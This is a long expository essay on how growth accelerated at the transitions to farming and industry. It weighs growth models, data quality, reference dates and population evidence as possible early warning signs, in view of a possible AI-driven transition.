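# Early signs of past economic transitions, and whether similar signs could warn of one driven by AI

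## Growth regimes, transitions between them, and what counts as an early sign

Human economies have twice begun to grow much faster, first with farming, from about 10,000 years ago, and then with industry, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that hardly anyone foresaw either change. Growth could speed up a third time, and Roodman thinks artificial intelligence (AI) is the most plausible cause. The two past transitions are the closest thing to evidence on whether anything measurable would change before a third, and how long before.

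A growth regime is a long period in which an economy's output grows at a roughly typical pace by a typical means, such as foraging, farming or industry. A transition is a shift from one regime to a faster one. The most convenient measure of pace is the doubling time, the number of years output takes to double, which is about 70 years at 1 percent annual growth and about 700 years at 0.1 percent. World output in 2019 was $74 trillion, twice its level in 2000 according to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, so the recent doubling time is about 19 years.

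### Hanson's three regimes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, quantified the idea of separate regimes, which he calls "modes". In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted 54 estimates of world output, reaching back to two million BC, with a few components, each growing at its own constant rate. His preferred version has three components.

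| Regime | Doubling time | When it became the larger part of output | Speed-up over the previous regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | from the start of the data | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

On this fit, each regime grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. The last row looks odd, since world output has never doubled in 6.3 years and few people would date industry to 2020. Hanson explains this by saying that the world is still in the middle of a slow transition.

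How slow a transition is depends on how the components combine. Hanson used a formula that economists apply to inputs that can partly replace one another: output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the old part of the economy, y is the new part, and a measures how easily one substitutes for the other. At a = 1 the two parts add up. With a larger a, the economy switches sharply to whichever part is bigger, and with an a near zero, the growth rate moves gradually from the old pace to the new. The best-fitting values of a were 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson's interpretation is that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour. On this reading, industry arrived more smoothly because it complemented farming, since better farming freed workers for industry and farms adopted industrial techniques.

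The formula also gives the length of each transition. Overall growth is a weighted average of the growth rates of the old and new parts of the economy. With Hanson's numbers, the weight on the new part rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry. The second transition was smooth in the sense that 430 years is nearly 70 doublings at the full industrial pace, whereas 2,400 years is fewer than three doublings of a farming economy.

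These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. A simpler version, which adds the components together, needs four, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and the 58-year component has no obvious meaning except to smooth the transition from farming to industry. Hanson also refitted his preferred version using only data up to 1900. The industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date at which industry overtakes the older economy moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that such fits estimate the timing of a transition less reliably than the pace of growth. This limits their use for early warning, which depends more on timing than on pace.

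World output is a poor place to look for an early sign of a transition. Hanson sketched a further transition, as gradual in its own terms as the industrial one, to a regime in which output doubles every 2.3 weeks. In his sketch, the growth rate was less than 0.4 percent above its former value in the year before the change became noticeable. A year later it was 6 percent above, and within six years output had multiplied by more than it had in the previous two million years. The 2.3 weeks is an extrapolation from a couple of cases and deserves little trust. But the reason the warning comes late is more general, since a fast-growing part of a slow-growing whole barely affects the total until that part is already large.

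Hanson suggests looking for that part while it is still small, as a process inside the old economy that already grows at about the pace the whole economy will later reach. His candidate for industry is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He offers this as weak evidence and notes the main difficulty, which is that many things outgrow the economy for a while, and almost all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. In a later restatement for a general audience, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he described the past transitions as "abrupt, seemingly unheralded". Testing whether they were unheralded requires narrower and better-measured series than world output.

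### One long acceleration

The economist Michael Kremer explained much the same history without dividing it into regimes. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) starts from a Malthusian economy, where land is fixed, so a larger population pushes wages down. Land is the limiting factor, the input whose scarcity holds growth back. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous figure, doubling the number of workers on the same fields raises the harvest by only 59 percent, and income per head falls by 21 percent. When someone invents a better plough, incomes rise for a time, but population then grows until income per head is back where it was, so the lasting effect is a larger population.

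To this Kremer adds one assumption about invention. Each person has the same chance of thinking of something useful, and once one person has thought of it everybody can use it, so a larger population improves its technology faster. Technology sets the size of the population, and population sets the pace of technology. Put together, the two give

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

where p is population, g is research productivity per person and 1 − α is the share of land. A population twice as large grows twice as fast. Doubling times shrink continuously, and nothing in the equation corresponds to an agricultural or an industrial revolution.

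The population figures Kremer assembled do rise in this way. Growth was below 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, then 0.037 percent a year up to the year 1, and 0.073 percent from then to 1600. He also found a natural experiment in the rising seas at the end of the last ice age, which cut several regions off from one another. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area and so presumably by starting population. This is decent evidence that population drives invention, but it has little bearing on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. Kremer's own statistics are inconclusive on that question, because a test for a break in 1800 finds none in the full series but does find one if the series stops in 1960.

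Taken literally, an equation of this type reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that date, presumably in jest, as Friday 13 November 2026. In Kremer's figures, population growth peaks at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then slows.

Roodman tested a looser form, in which the growth rate of output is proportional to output raised to a power B. Growth is steady if B is zero and accelerates if B is above zero. When B is one, the growth rate is proportional to output itself, as in Kremer's rule for population. For world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, well above zero given a standard error of 0.05. But output in the first century of industrialisation was higher than the earlier data predicted, and output since 1960 has been lower. One would expect both deviations if growth moved in steps.

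### The data under both readings

Both readings rely on estimates of output before modern times, not measurements. Most of Hanson's series comes from De Long (1998), *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, which multiplied population estimates by estimates of income per head. For years before 1820, De Long calculated income per head from the rate of population growth, so the output curve for nearly all of the hunting and farming regimes is derived from population estimates. He notes that the various long-run population estimates mostly agree, but that this does not make them correct.

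The estimates from 10,000 BC onwards come largely from one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, reviewed its methods and judged the figures for most countries before 1500 "little more than guesses". McEvedy and Jones often started from the kind of economy they thought a region had and the number of people it could feed. They preferred their total for the year 1 partly because it fit an exponential curve better. A researcher who fits exponentials to these numbers therefore recovers some of the compilers' own assumptions. That bias favours Hanson's reading, a point Kremer made in defending his own work.

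The data are worse for the period before 10,000 BC. Hanson's figure of half a million people in 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 calculation in which Roodman found an error, since the stated area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. Hanson has since conceded, in *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". In the same post he expects the transition to farming to have been about as smooth as the transition to industry, although his earlier fit showed a sharp one.

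The most detailed critique of the view that growth accelerated continuously is Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book, and concluded that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as a long acceleration. A commenter on the essay agreed that the data from the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since a 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 would erase the apparent acceleration. But the commenter also argued that a model with three separate regimes fits the data after 1500, the most reliable available, poorly, even though its extra parameters should help it fit better. Roodman mostly sided with the commenter, but in his own comment on the essay he allowed that the accelerations "may be best seen as episodic"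 and pointed out that both views leave room for another acceleration.

On current evidence, distinct growth regimes seem somewhat more likely than smooth acceleration for industry, but world totals cannot settle the question for farming. The answer affects what can count as an early sign. If the regimes are real, a sign can precede a definite change in the growth rate. If growth has been accelerating all along, anything that grows with the economy was already rising before the transition, so a rise means little unless it departs from that trend.

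### Measures that are narrower than output

Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour, capital and land. If a farm with the same workers, tools and fields harvests 110 sacks of grain instead of 100, its total factor productivity has risen by 10 percent. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity grows additively, by constant amounts (100, 110, 120) rather than constant percentages (100, 110, 121), and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also finds additive growth across countries and periods. If they are right, the industrial transition consisted of several smaller ones.

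A factor share is the part of all income that goes to labour, to capital or to land. If 60 sacks of a 100-sack harvest go to the labourers, 10 to the owner of the ploughs and 30 to the landlord, the shares are 60, 10 and 30 percent. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that about two-thirds of income in rich countries today goes directly to wages.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one holder has everything. If a tenth of households share all the wealth equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 0.9. Archaeologists studying societies that left no accounts need a proxy, which is something they can measure in place of something they can't, such as house size in place of wealth.

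### Early, late and why

A sign is early relative to a reference date, the date chosen as the start of a transition. A leading sign is a measurable change that comes before that date, a coincident sign comes at the same time, and a lagging sign comes after. The lead time is the number of years from a leading sign to the reference date.

Historians disagree about when each transition began, and the lead time of an early sign depends on the date chosen. For example, Hanson's series for scientific journals doubles every 15 years from about 1750. In his four-component fit, growth first sped up around 1730 and the industrial component took over in 1903, while his preferred fit puts the takeover in 2020. The journal series lags the first date by 20 years but leads the second by about 150 and the third by 270.

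Timing alone also doesn't explain why a sign came first. The sign may help cause the transition, as population growth does in Kremer's model. It may be a precondition, which the transition requires but which can exist for centuries without leading to one; Hanson mentions models in which a faster regime is impossible until an economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or it may be a by-product of changes already under way that appears before their effect on output. The journals could be any of these. They may have spread the knowledge that made industry possible, or a society that was already changing may have had more people who read and wrote them.

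A by-product of a transition can be as useful to a forecaster as a cause, just as a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. A precondition is more likely to mislead, because it is present before every transition but also in many places where none follows. Forecasters need to count these false starts, in which the signs appeared but no lasting transition followed, to judge how much a sign is worth. A separate concern is that a cause may matter in only one regime. A change that mattered because land was scarce may not matter once something else is the limiting factor.

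The historical record allows a test of five families of signs:

- population, meaning the number of people, how densely they live and whether they stay in one place
- energy use, meaning the fuel and food energy that people consume and the land it takes to supply them
- institutions, from rules about owning and inheriting property to scientific societies
- invention, which shows in new techniques, in publications and patents, and eventually in total factor productivity
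- inequality, whether in Gini coefficients of wealth, in wages or in factor shares

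## Fixing the date of each transition

Scholars have not agreed on a reference date for either transition. The plausible dates span more than two thousand years for farming in southwest Asia and more than five hundred for industry in England. The Glorious Revolution of 1688, which shifted power from the English Crown to Parliament, would be a leading sign if the reference date is 1760, a traditional date for the start of the Industrial Revolution, but a lagging sign if it is 1600, when English productivity may have started to grow.

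### From first cultivation to domesticated crops

Cultivation means tending plants, wild or not, while domestication is a heritable change in the plants, which may follow much later. In southwest Asia, people probably cultivated wild wheat and barley for many centuries before either was domesticated.

The oldest site where people may have cultivated plants is too old to provide a sensible reference date for the transition to farming. At Ohalo II, a camp beside the Sea of Galilee from about 23,000 years ago, archaeologists found many wild cereal grains, plants of the kind that later became field weeds, and the earliest known sickle blades. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* concludes that the inhabitants grew cereals on a small scale, but reports no evidence that the practice continued. Dating the transition from the first cultivation anywhere would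 therefore put its start more than eleven thousand years before cultivation spread.

Sustained cultivation probably began between 9700 and 8700 BC. Archaeologists have inferred it at more than a dozen sites across the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the southern Levant through southeastern Turkey to western Iran, and many of those sites date from that millennium. All the cereals there were still wild or nearly so.

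Domesticated wheat was present by about 8500 BC at Nevalı Çori in southeastern Turkey. *Pathways to plant domestication in Southeast Anatolia based on new data* reports a re-examination of wheat chaff from the site. Of 355 undamaged pieces, 39 were of the domesticated type, 243 were wild and 73 were possibly domesticated, so the domesticated share was between 11 and 32 percent. Domesticated cereals became dominant across the Fertile Crescent only between 7500 and 6300 BC. *Between domestication and civilization* puts the end of domestication in western Asia at 7500 to 7000 BC and the length of the whole process at 2,000 to 3,000 years.

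### The evidence that domestication was slow

These dates depend on how an ear of wheat or barley breaks. A wild ear falls apart when it ripens and scatters its grain, leaving a smooth scar where each segment came away. A domesticated ear stays whole until someone threshes it, which leaves a rough scar. The difference comes from mutations in two genes, and a wild plant with such a mutation spreads its seed badly. But if people harvest ripe ears and sow the next crop from their stores, the mutant spreads because more of its grain ends up in the store. The proportion of rough scars at a site is therefore a proxy for how far domestication had gone.

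Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, compared scars from two settlements at el-Hemmeh in southern Jordan. In the older settlement, from about 9400 to 8700 BC, they found no domesticated emmer wheat and only a few rough scars in barley. About a tenth of scars in modern wild barley are also rough, so a few don't show that the barley was domesticated. In the later settlement, from 7500 to 7000 BC, both cereals were largely domesticated. Because 1,200 years separate the two settlements, el-Hemmeh alone can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden. Stronger evidence that it was gradual comes from sites of intermediate date, such as Nevalı Çori, where wild and domesticated ears occur together.

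Archaeologists at first expected a faster change. According to *Reticulated Origin of Domesticated Emmer Wheat Supports a Dynamic Model*, experiments on how quickly suitable husbandry could domesticate a wild cereal shaped much of the early work. Some researchers still think the change was fast. *Synchronous Environmental and Cultural Change in the Emergence of Agricultural Economies* describes their model, in which people in southeastern Turkey and northern Syria deliberately domesticated each species in a short episode, and the crops then spread. In the rival model, many communities domesticated plants slowly and unintentionally.

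*When half is more than the whole* challenges the slow model by warning against a simple reading of the proportions of wild and domesticated ears. A mixture might mean that a plant population was halfway through domestication, or that a household grew domesticated wheat and still gathered wild barley from the hills. The slow model seems better supported, since the proportions move in the same direction across the region over some two thousand years. But the objection is a good reason not to trust any precise figure for the pace of domestication.

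The date of first cultivation is even less certain, because tended wild plants have the same scars as untended ones. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* lists the indirect evidence archaeologists have used instead: grains that get larger over time, the wild ancestors of crops replacing other gathered plants, and possible field weeds. Whitlam and colleagues cast doubt on the first and third. Using carbon isotopes, which indicate how much water a plant had while its grain was forming, they found that larger barley grains tended to come from wetter conditions. Barley grains at el-Hemmeh were on average hardly larger after domestication (2.47 mm across) than before it (2.40 mm). The weeds in nine samples from the older settlement and a neighbouring site suggested that the soil was not tilled every year.

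Whitlam and colleagues still believe that people managed these cereals, perhaps by keeping grazing animals away and occasionally resowing. If so, 9700 BC marks the start of a practice much looser than farming.

### When cultivation became common

Another approach is to date the transition to when crops became the main source of plant food, regardless of their genes. The Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) project has compiled a database of about 53,000 residential buildings from around 4,000 settlements. Its contributors also recorded when innovations such as plant domestication first appeared in each region, as Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025) explain in *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*.

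*100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) uses two dates from this database. The "earliest" date is when cultivation first occurred in a region. The "common" date is when cultivation had changed the economy as a whole, with a benchmark of more than half of all plants produced. Both dates are based on the judgement of the experts who supplied the data.

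The gap between the earliest cultivation in a region and the date when cultivation became common depends on how farming arrived. Migrants who brought crops with them, as the first farmers in much of Europe did, grew them on a large scale from the start, so the two dates coincide. The gap is long where local people domesticated plants themselves or took up farming gradually. Suppose large villages appeared 500 years before cultivation became common in one region of each kind. They would then appear 500 years before the earliest cultivation in the region with migrants, but could appear a thousand years after it in the other. The date when cultivation became common is therefore better for comparing regions.

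In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) count years from the date when cultivation became common. They place Dura Europos, a city in northern Mesopotamia with a mean date of about 40 BC, some 7,980 years after that point. This implies that cultivation was common there by about 8000 BC, 1,700 years after the earliest plausible start of sustained cultivation and about 500 years after the domesticated wheat at Nevalı Çori.

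The common date is also at least 500 years before domesticated ears became dominant, although Kerig and colleagues sometimes describe it as the date when domesticated plants were common. It most likely refers to cultivated plants, many of them still wild in form. Cultivation is probably the right thing to date for a question about economic growth, since cultivated wild barley also feeds people. Hanson's much later date for farming, 4856 BC, averages over regions that adopted it thousands of years apart.

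### Rival dates for England

England has far better records, and its candidate dates run from the thirteenth century to the nineteenth. The earliest comes from annual estimates of gross domestic product (GDP) per head from 1270 onwards, made by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) summarises them and adds an estimate for 1086 from Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of landed property. To calculate GDP per head from output, Broadberry and his co-authors multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, did the equivalent for livestock, added indices for industry and services, and divided by population. For farming, they used manorial accounts up to 1492 and inventories of dead farmers' estates from 1553. For the years between, they inferred how much food people would have bought at the prices and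 wages of the time.

On these figures, GDP per head grew by an average of 0.13 percent a year between 1086 and 1700 and by 0.48 percent between 1700 and 1870. The claim that growth began in the Middle Ages is based on the first rate being above zero. But GDP per head stagnated from 1270 to 1348, rose sharply until 1400, plateaued until about 1650 and then began to rise again. The annual data start in the thirteenth century, but they show no change of direction then.

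Growth in output per head can't date the industrial transition by itself. Output per head rose sharply after the Black Death of 1348, which killed a third of the population within three years and left the survivors with more land each. It grew slightly faster in those decades than in the first half of the nineteenth century, when steam power was spreading and the population was growing rapidly.

The two latest candidate dates are more traditional. Many historians have dated the start of the Industrial Revolution to around 1760, and an older view held that growth itself began with it, around 1800. In the 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley undermined this view by lowering the estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution. If Britain reached its nineteenth-century income through slower growth, it must have been richer when the Industrial Revolution began,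 so a good deal of growth had already happened by the mid-eighteenth century.

### Productivity from wages and population

The case for 1600 comes from *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025), which estimates total factor productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. It distinguishes gains due to better methods from gains or losses due to population change. Their working paper of the same title (2021, revised September 2024) gives the method in full.

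The simplest version begins with an economy that makes everything from labour and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is productivity, Z is land and L is labour. If employers keep hiring until one more worker adds only as much output as the wage, then the real wage W equals (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α. Taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, gives the labour demand equation:

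w = φ + a − αl

The lower-case letters are the logarithms of the wage, productivity and labour, and φ is a constant that includes the fixed amount of land. Higher productivity raises wages, while more workers on the same land lower them by an amount that depends on α. Records exist for wages and, less directly, for population, which stands in for labour. Once α is known, productivity can be estimated as the part of wages that labour doesn't explain.

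α is hard to estimate because population and wages influence each other, and productivity affects both, so a simple correlation between them could mislead. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore used the Black Death, a large change in population that had nothing to do with the economy. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and divided the rise in log wages by the fall in log population. They skipped the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their level before the plague. This gave an α of 0.70, which means that losing 30 percent of the workers raises wages by about 28 percent. When they instead estimated α from the whole period, with a model of how population responds to income, the productivity series came out much the same.

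A plot of wages against population shows the main finding even without the statistics. From 1250 to 1300, the population grew and wages fell. Over the next century and a half, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose steeply. Then the population recovered and wages fell again, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. In the equation, if w and l are the same at two dates, a must be the same too, so productivity was about the same in 1630 as in 1300, despite the large swings in wages. After 1630, wages were higher than they had previously been at the same population.

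An example shows how the equation can be used to estimate the size of such a shift. Suppose α is 0.5, the population grows by 20 percent and wages stay the same. With no change in productivity, the extra workers would have pushed wages down by about 9 percent. For wages to hold steady, productivity must have risen by a factor of 1.2^0.5, or about 9.5 percent. If α were 0.7, productivity must have risen by nearly 14 percent, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of α.

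In the published version, estimated productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The 95 percent ranges in the working paper are 1 to 4 percent a decade for the middle period and 3 to 8 percent for the last. Even at 5 percent a decade, productivity would take about 140 years to double.

### How firm the date of 1600 is

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the date of only one of the two turning points between the three periods. They estimated the first break from the data, allowing any date between 1550 and 1800, and fixed the second at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution. They also allowed land's importance in production to fall only after 1760, partly because that is a traditional starting date for the Industrial Revolution and partly because their figures for the capital stock begin then. Their results are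 therefore not independent evidence for 1760 or 1810.

How much growth accelerated in 1810 also depends on the model. In the version with only land and labour, productivity growth jumps from 4 to 19 percent a decade. When the model includes capital and the falling importance of land, the jump is from 2 to 5 percent. In an earlier draft, which Steinsson summarised in an essay, growth rose only from 3 to 4 percent.

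The date of the first break is uncertain. In the simplest version, 1600 is the most likely date, followed closely by 1610 and 1620. There is a 60 percent probability that the break came before 1640 and a 73 percent probability that it came before 1680. The more elaborate versions also favour 1600. But growth of 2 percent a decade adds only about 6 percent in 30 years, which is hard to see in medieval and early modern data, so the break could easily have come in 1630.

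Several assumptions behind the estimate could fail:

- **Wages might not reflect what workers produced.** Many medieval workers were not free to bargain, which is one reason Bouscasse and colleagues used the pay of unskilled builders. A constant degree of coercion would not affect the results, but a gradual decline in coercion would look like productivity growth.
- **People might have worked more days.** The main estimates assume that labour moves in line with population. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that days worked fell sharply after the Black Death, returned to their old level by the early seventeenth century and then kept rising. Including their series raises the two growth rates to 3 and 6 percent a decade but leaves the starting date alone.
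- **The population figures might be wrong.** Before 1540, they come from scattered records of villages and manors. Substituting the figures of Broadberry and his co-authors makes little difference.
- **The slope might have changed.** The model holds α constant from 1250 to 1760, and the main estimate takes it from a single catastrophe.

Productivity is also a residual, so it includes the effects of foreign trade, colonial exploitation and changes in who controlled the land, as well as better techniques. A break in 1600 therefore doesn't establish that the English became more inventive then.

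### Clark's series and Broadberry's

The economic historian Gregory Clark reached a very different result: English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. He estimated productivity from what each input earned, as a weighted average of changes in real wages, land rents and the return on capital. The logic is that an economy can pay all its inputs more only if it produces more with them. Bouscasse and colleagues, who took their wage data from Clark, estimate that productivity was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's 2010 series, which created a false fall of about 22 percent between the 1540s and the 1550s. Clark later corrected it. Most of the rest comes from how the two methods weight and measure the earnings of each input.

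Clark's series is hard to believe. Robert Allen, another economic historian, found that productivity in English farming alone rose by 162 percent between 1500 and 1850. Clark himself wrote that the swings in his series, unless they were measurement error, implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the pre-industrial economy. Broadberry rejects Clark's related series for GDP per head because it assumes that people always worked the same number of days a year, and so closely follows daily wages.

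The disagreement between Broadberry and Bouscasse and colleagues is harder to resolve. Broadberry finds that productivity accounts for about half of the growth in GDP per head in most of the periods when it grew, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600. Much of this difference may come from the weight each gives to land. Broadberry uses 0.2 for most of the period, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate 0.54 for pre-industrial England. If a population halves and its land stays the same, the extra land per person raises output per head by 15 percent with the first weight and by 45 percent with the second. With the lower weight, more of the growth after the Black Death therefore counts as productivity growth.

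Broadberry argues that GDP per head rose while daily wages did not because people worked more days. That explanation fits the period after 1630 well. It fits the comparison between 1300 and 1630 less well, because Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that days worked had only returned to their old level by then. On balance, the case for stagnant productivity before 1600 looks somewhat stronger. The disagreement has a limited effect on the reference date, because Broadberry's estimates show GDP per head starting to rise again around 1650, within half a century of the break that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate.

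No single date is right for every purpose, but a sign that came before all the dates for its transition was early whichever date is used. Six dates are serious candidates.

| Transition | Reference date | What happened | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, southwest Asia | 9700 BC | Earliest plausible start of sustained cultivation | Indirect evidence, partly in doubt |
| | 8500 BC | Domesticated wheat present, as a minority | Chaff from one site |
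| | 8000 BC | Cultivation common | Expert judgement, for northern Mesopotamia |
| Industry, England | 1600 | Sustained productivity growth begins | Statistical estimate, possibly decades too early |
| | 1760 | Industrial Revolution begins | Convention |
| | 1810 | Productivity growth speeds up | Assumed in the model |

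## Population, settlement and food storage before farming

Population should have risen before people began to grow crops if crowding pushed them into farming, and afterwards if farming caused the growth. There are no population counts from the time, so researchers infer the order from indirect evidence, mainly radiocarbon dates, genomes and the size of settlements. The order differs from region to region. In southwest Asia, which has the most detailed record, the largest rise seems to have come late.

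### How radiocarbon dates become a population curve

Most recent estimates of prehistoric population assume, as the archaeologist John Rick proposed in 1987, that the more people lived in a place, the more charcoal, bone and seeds they left for archaeologists to date. Researchers can then plot a few thousand dates from one region by age to estimate how its population changed, but not how many people lived there.

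Turning dates into a curve takes three steps, and the first is calibration. Radiocarbon ages differ from calendar ages because the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere has varied, so researchers convert one to the other using a reference curve with wiggles and plateaus. On a plateau, samples centuries apart in age have indistinguishable radiocarbon ages. A calibrated date is therefore a spread of probabilities across calendar years, sometimes with several peaks.

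Next, researchers combine the dates. Many add up the spreads, which gives a summed probability distribution. Others use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump over each date and adds up the humps. Finally, they correct for lost material, because older remains have had longer to rot or wash away. The usual formula, from Surovell and colleagues, assumes that the amount surviving from t years ago is proportional to (t + 2,176)^−1.39. Dividing the curve by this quantity makes a date from 10,000 years ago count about twice as much as one from 5,000 years ago.

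The result can mislead in several ways. Crema (2022), in *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates*, gives the example of ten dates that certainly belong to one period and a hundred dates that each have a one-in-ten chance of belonging to the next. Both sums are 10, so the curve is flat, although a rise and a fall are each more than 40 percent likely. Dating effort is also uneven. In one European database, a single site has 184 dates, while more than half of the 4,213 sites have only one. Crema is most concerned about biases that look like real history. Archaeologists looking for the earliest farming in a region may date more samples from that time, which would produce a bump that looks like the growth they expected to find.

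In *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025) advise that summed distributions "should no longer be used". They object that the method calibrates each date independently, then treats all the dates as coming from one population. Their alternative treats the samples as random events whose rate changes over time, and jointly estimates that rate, any abrupt changes in it and the samples' calendar ages. They acknowledge, however, that no statistical method can correct for an unrepresentative sample.

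These objections apply more strongly to short peaks than to trends that last a thousand years. Cemetery evidence also gives the longer trends some independent support. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) compared a European radiocarbon curve with the proportion of immature skeletons in cemeteries, which is higher when women have more children. The two were significantly correlated, and both indicated faster population growth after farming arrived.

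### Eastern North America before its first crops

The best case for population as a leading sign comes from eastern North America, where people domesticated several local plants. They had domesticated squash by 5,025 years ago, sunflower by 4,840, marshelder (an oily-seeded relative of the sunflower) by 4,400, and chenopod (a relative of quinoa) by 3,800. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (Weitzel and Codding, 2016) used the region to test two rival explanations of domestication.

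One explanation draws on niche construction, the idea that organisms reshape their own surroundings. On this view, people experimented with wild plants in times of plenty, so population should have been low and stable before domestication. The other comes from behavioural ecology, which assumes that foragers take the most rewarding foods first. They would turn to small seeds only once deer and other good foods had become scarce relative to the number of people. If so, population should have grown, or the supply of good food should have shrunk, before domestication.

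Weitzel and Codding drew an ellipse around the seven sites with the earliest domesticated plants and took all 3,750 usable dates within it from a Canadian database. After calibrating the dates, they kept the median of each and calculated two measures for every century: the density of dates and the number of sites with a date. They calculated each measure with and without the correction for lost material, which gave four curves. They then fitted a flexible line to each curve and looked for periods when the line was reliably rising or falling.

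All four curves rise significantly before domestication. In the corrected density curve, the rise lasts from 6,400 to 5,500 years ago, starting nearly 1,400 years before the first domesticated squash. The population roughly doubled between a low point about 6,900 years ago and a peak about 5,200 years ago. It then stayed level until about 3,800 years ago, when all four plants first appear together in quantity.

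This is good evidence against the prediction of a small, stable population. When Weitzel and Codding tried the methods on simulated data, the density method sometimes produced false changes, but the site counts very rarely did. The reference curve also has no troublesome plateau in the relevant millennia. Uneven dating is harder to rule out, especially in an area chosen for its famous early crops. The causal step also lacks direct support. Weitzel and Codding note that their results establish only that population rose, perhaps through immigration, and that they still need to test whether food became harder to get.

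Population growth seems less useful for predicting the start of farming than for explaining it. The same corrected curve also rises significantly from 14,100 to 13,000 years ago and from 10,400 to 9,100 years ago. The earlier rise could be a product of the correction. The later one also appears in the uncorrected data and the site counts, yet nobody in the region is known to have domesticated a plant for another four thousand years.

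Weitzel and Codding cite northern China and the tropical lowlands of Central and South America as places with no sign of a large or growing population before domestication. They argue that food ran short there for other reasons, such as environmental change at the end of the last ice age. They therefore claim more generally that demand for food exceeded supply. That may well be right, but it is much harder to test than a claim about population, since either more people or less game would confirm it.

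### Foragers and early farmers grew at the same pace

A doubling in 1,700 years was ordinary for foragers. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used 7,900 radiocarbon dates to estimate the growth of the forager population in Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, it grew by an average of 0.041 percent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same long-run rate. The rise before the first squash in eastern North America is therefore unusual only compared with the stagnation before and after it.

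Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not raise the long-run rate of population growth. Their averages cover thousands of years, but over periods of a century or so, population rose or fell more than ten times faster than the average. The finding counts against a lasting acceleration at the start of farming, but early farmers could still have multiplied for several centuries and then declined without much effect on the long-run figure.

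The calculation behind their argument also explains why total population responds so weakly to changes in how people live. For slow growth,

r ≈ ln(R₀) / T

where r is the annual growth rate, R₀ is the average number of daughters per woman after allowing for early deaths, and T is the length of a generation. Using a fuller version of this equation and the death rates of modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculate that growth of 0.04 percent a year requires 4.11 births per woman. At 4.15 births, growth doubles.

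Cemetery evidence suggests that farming added about two births per woman. If death rates had not changed, the extra births would have doubled the population in less than fifty years. Growth that fast did not last long, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births. A society could therefore go through a large change in fertility, diet and disease while its total population stayed close to its trend.

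### What living people's genomes suggest

Geneticists have tried to compensate for gaps in the archaeological record by estimating past population from the DNA of living people. They estimate effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic variation as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the number of people alive and depends on migration and marriage patterns as well as headcount.

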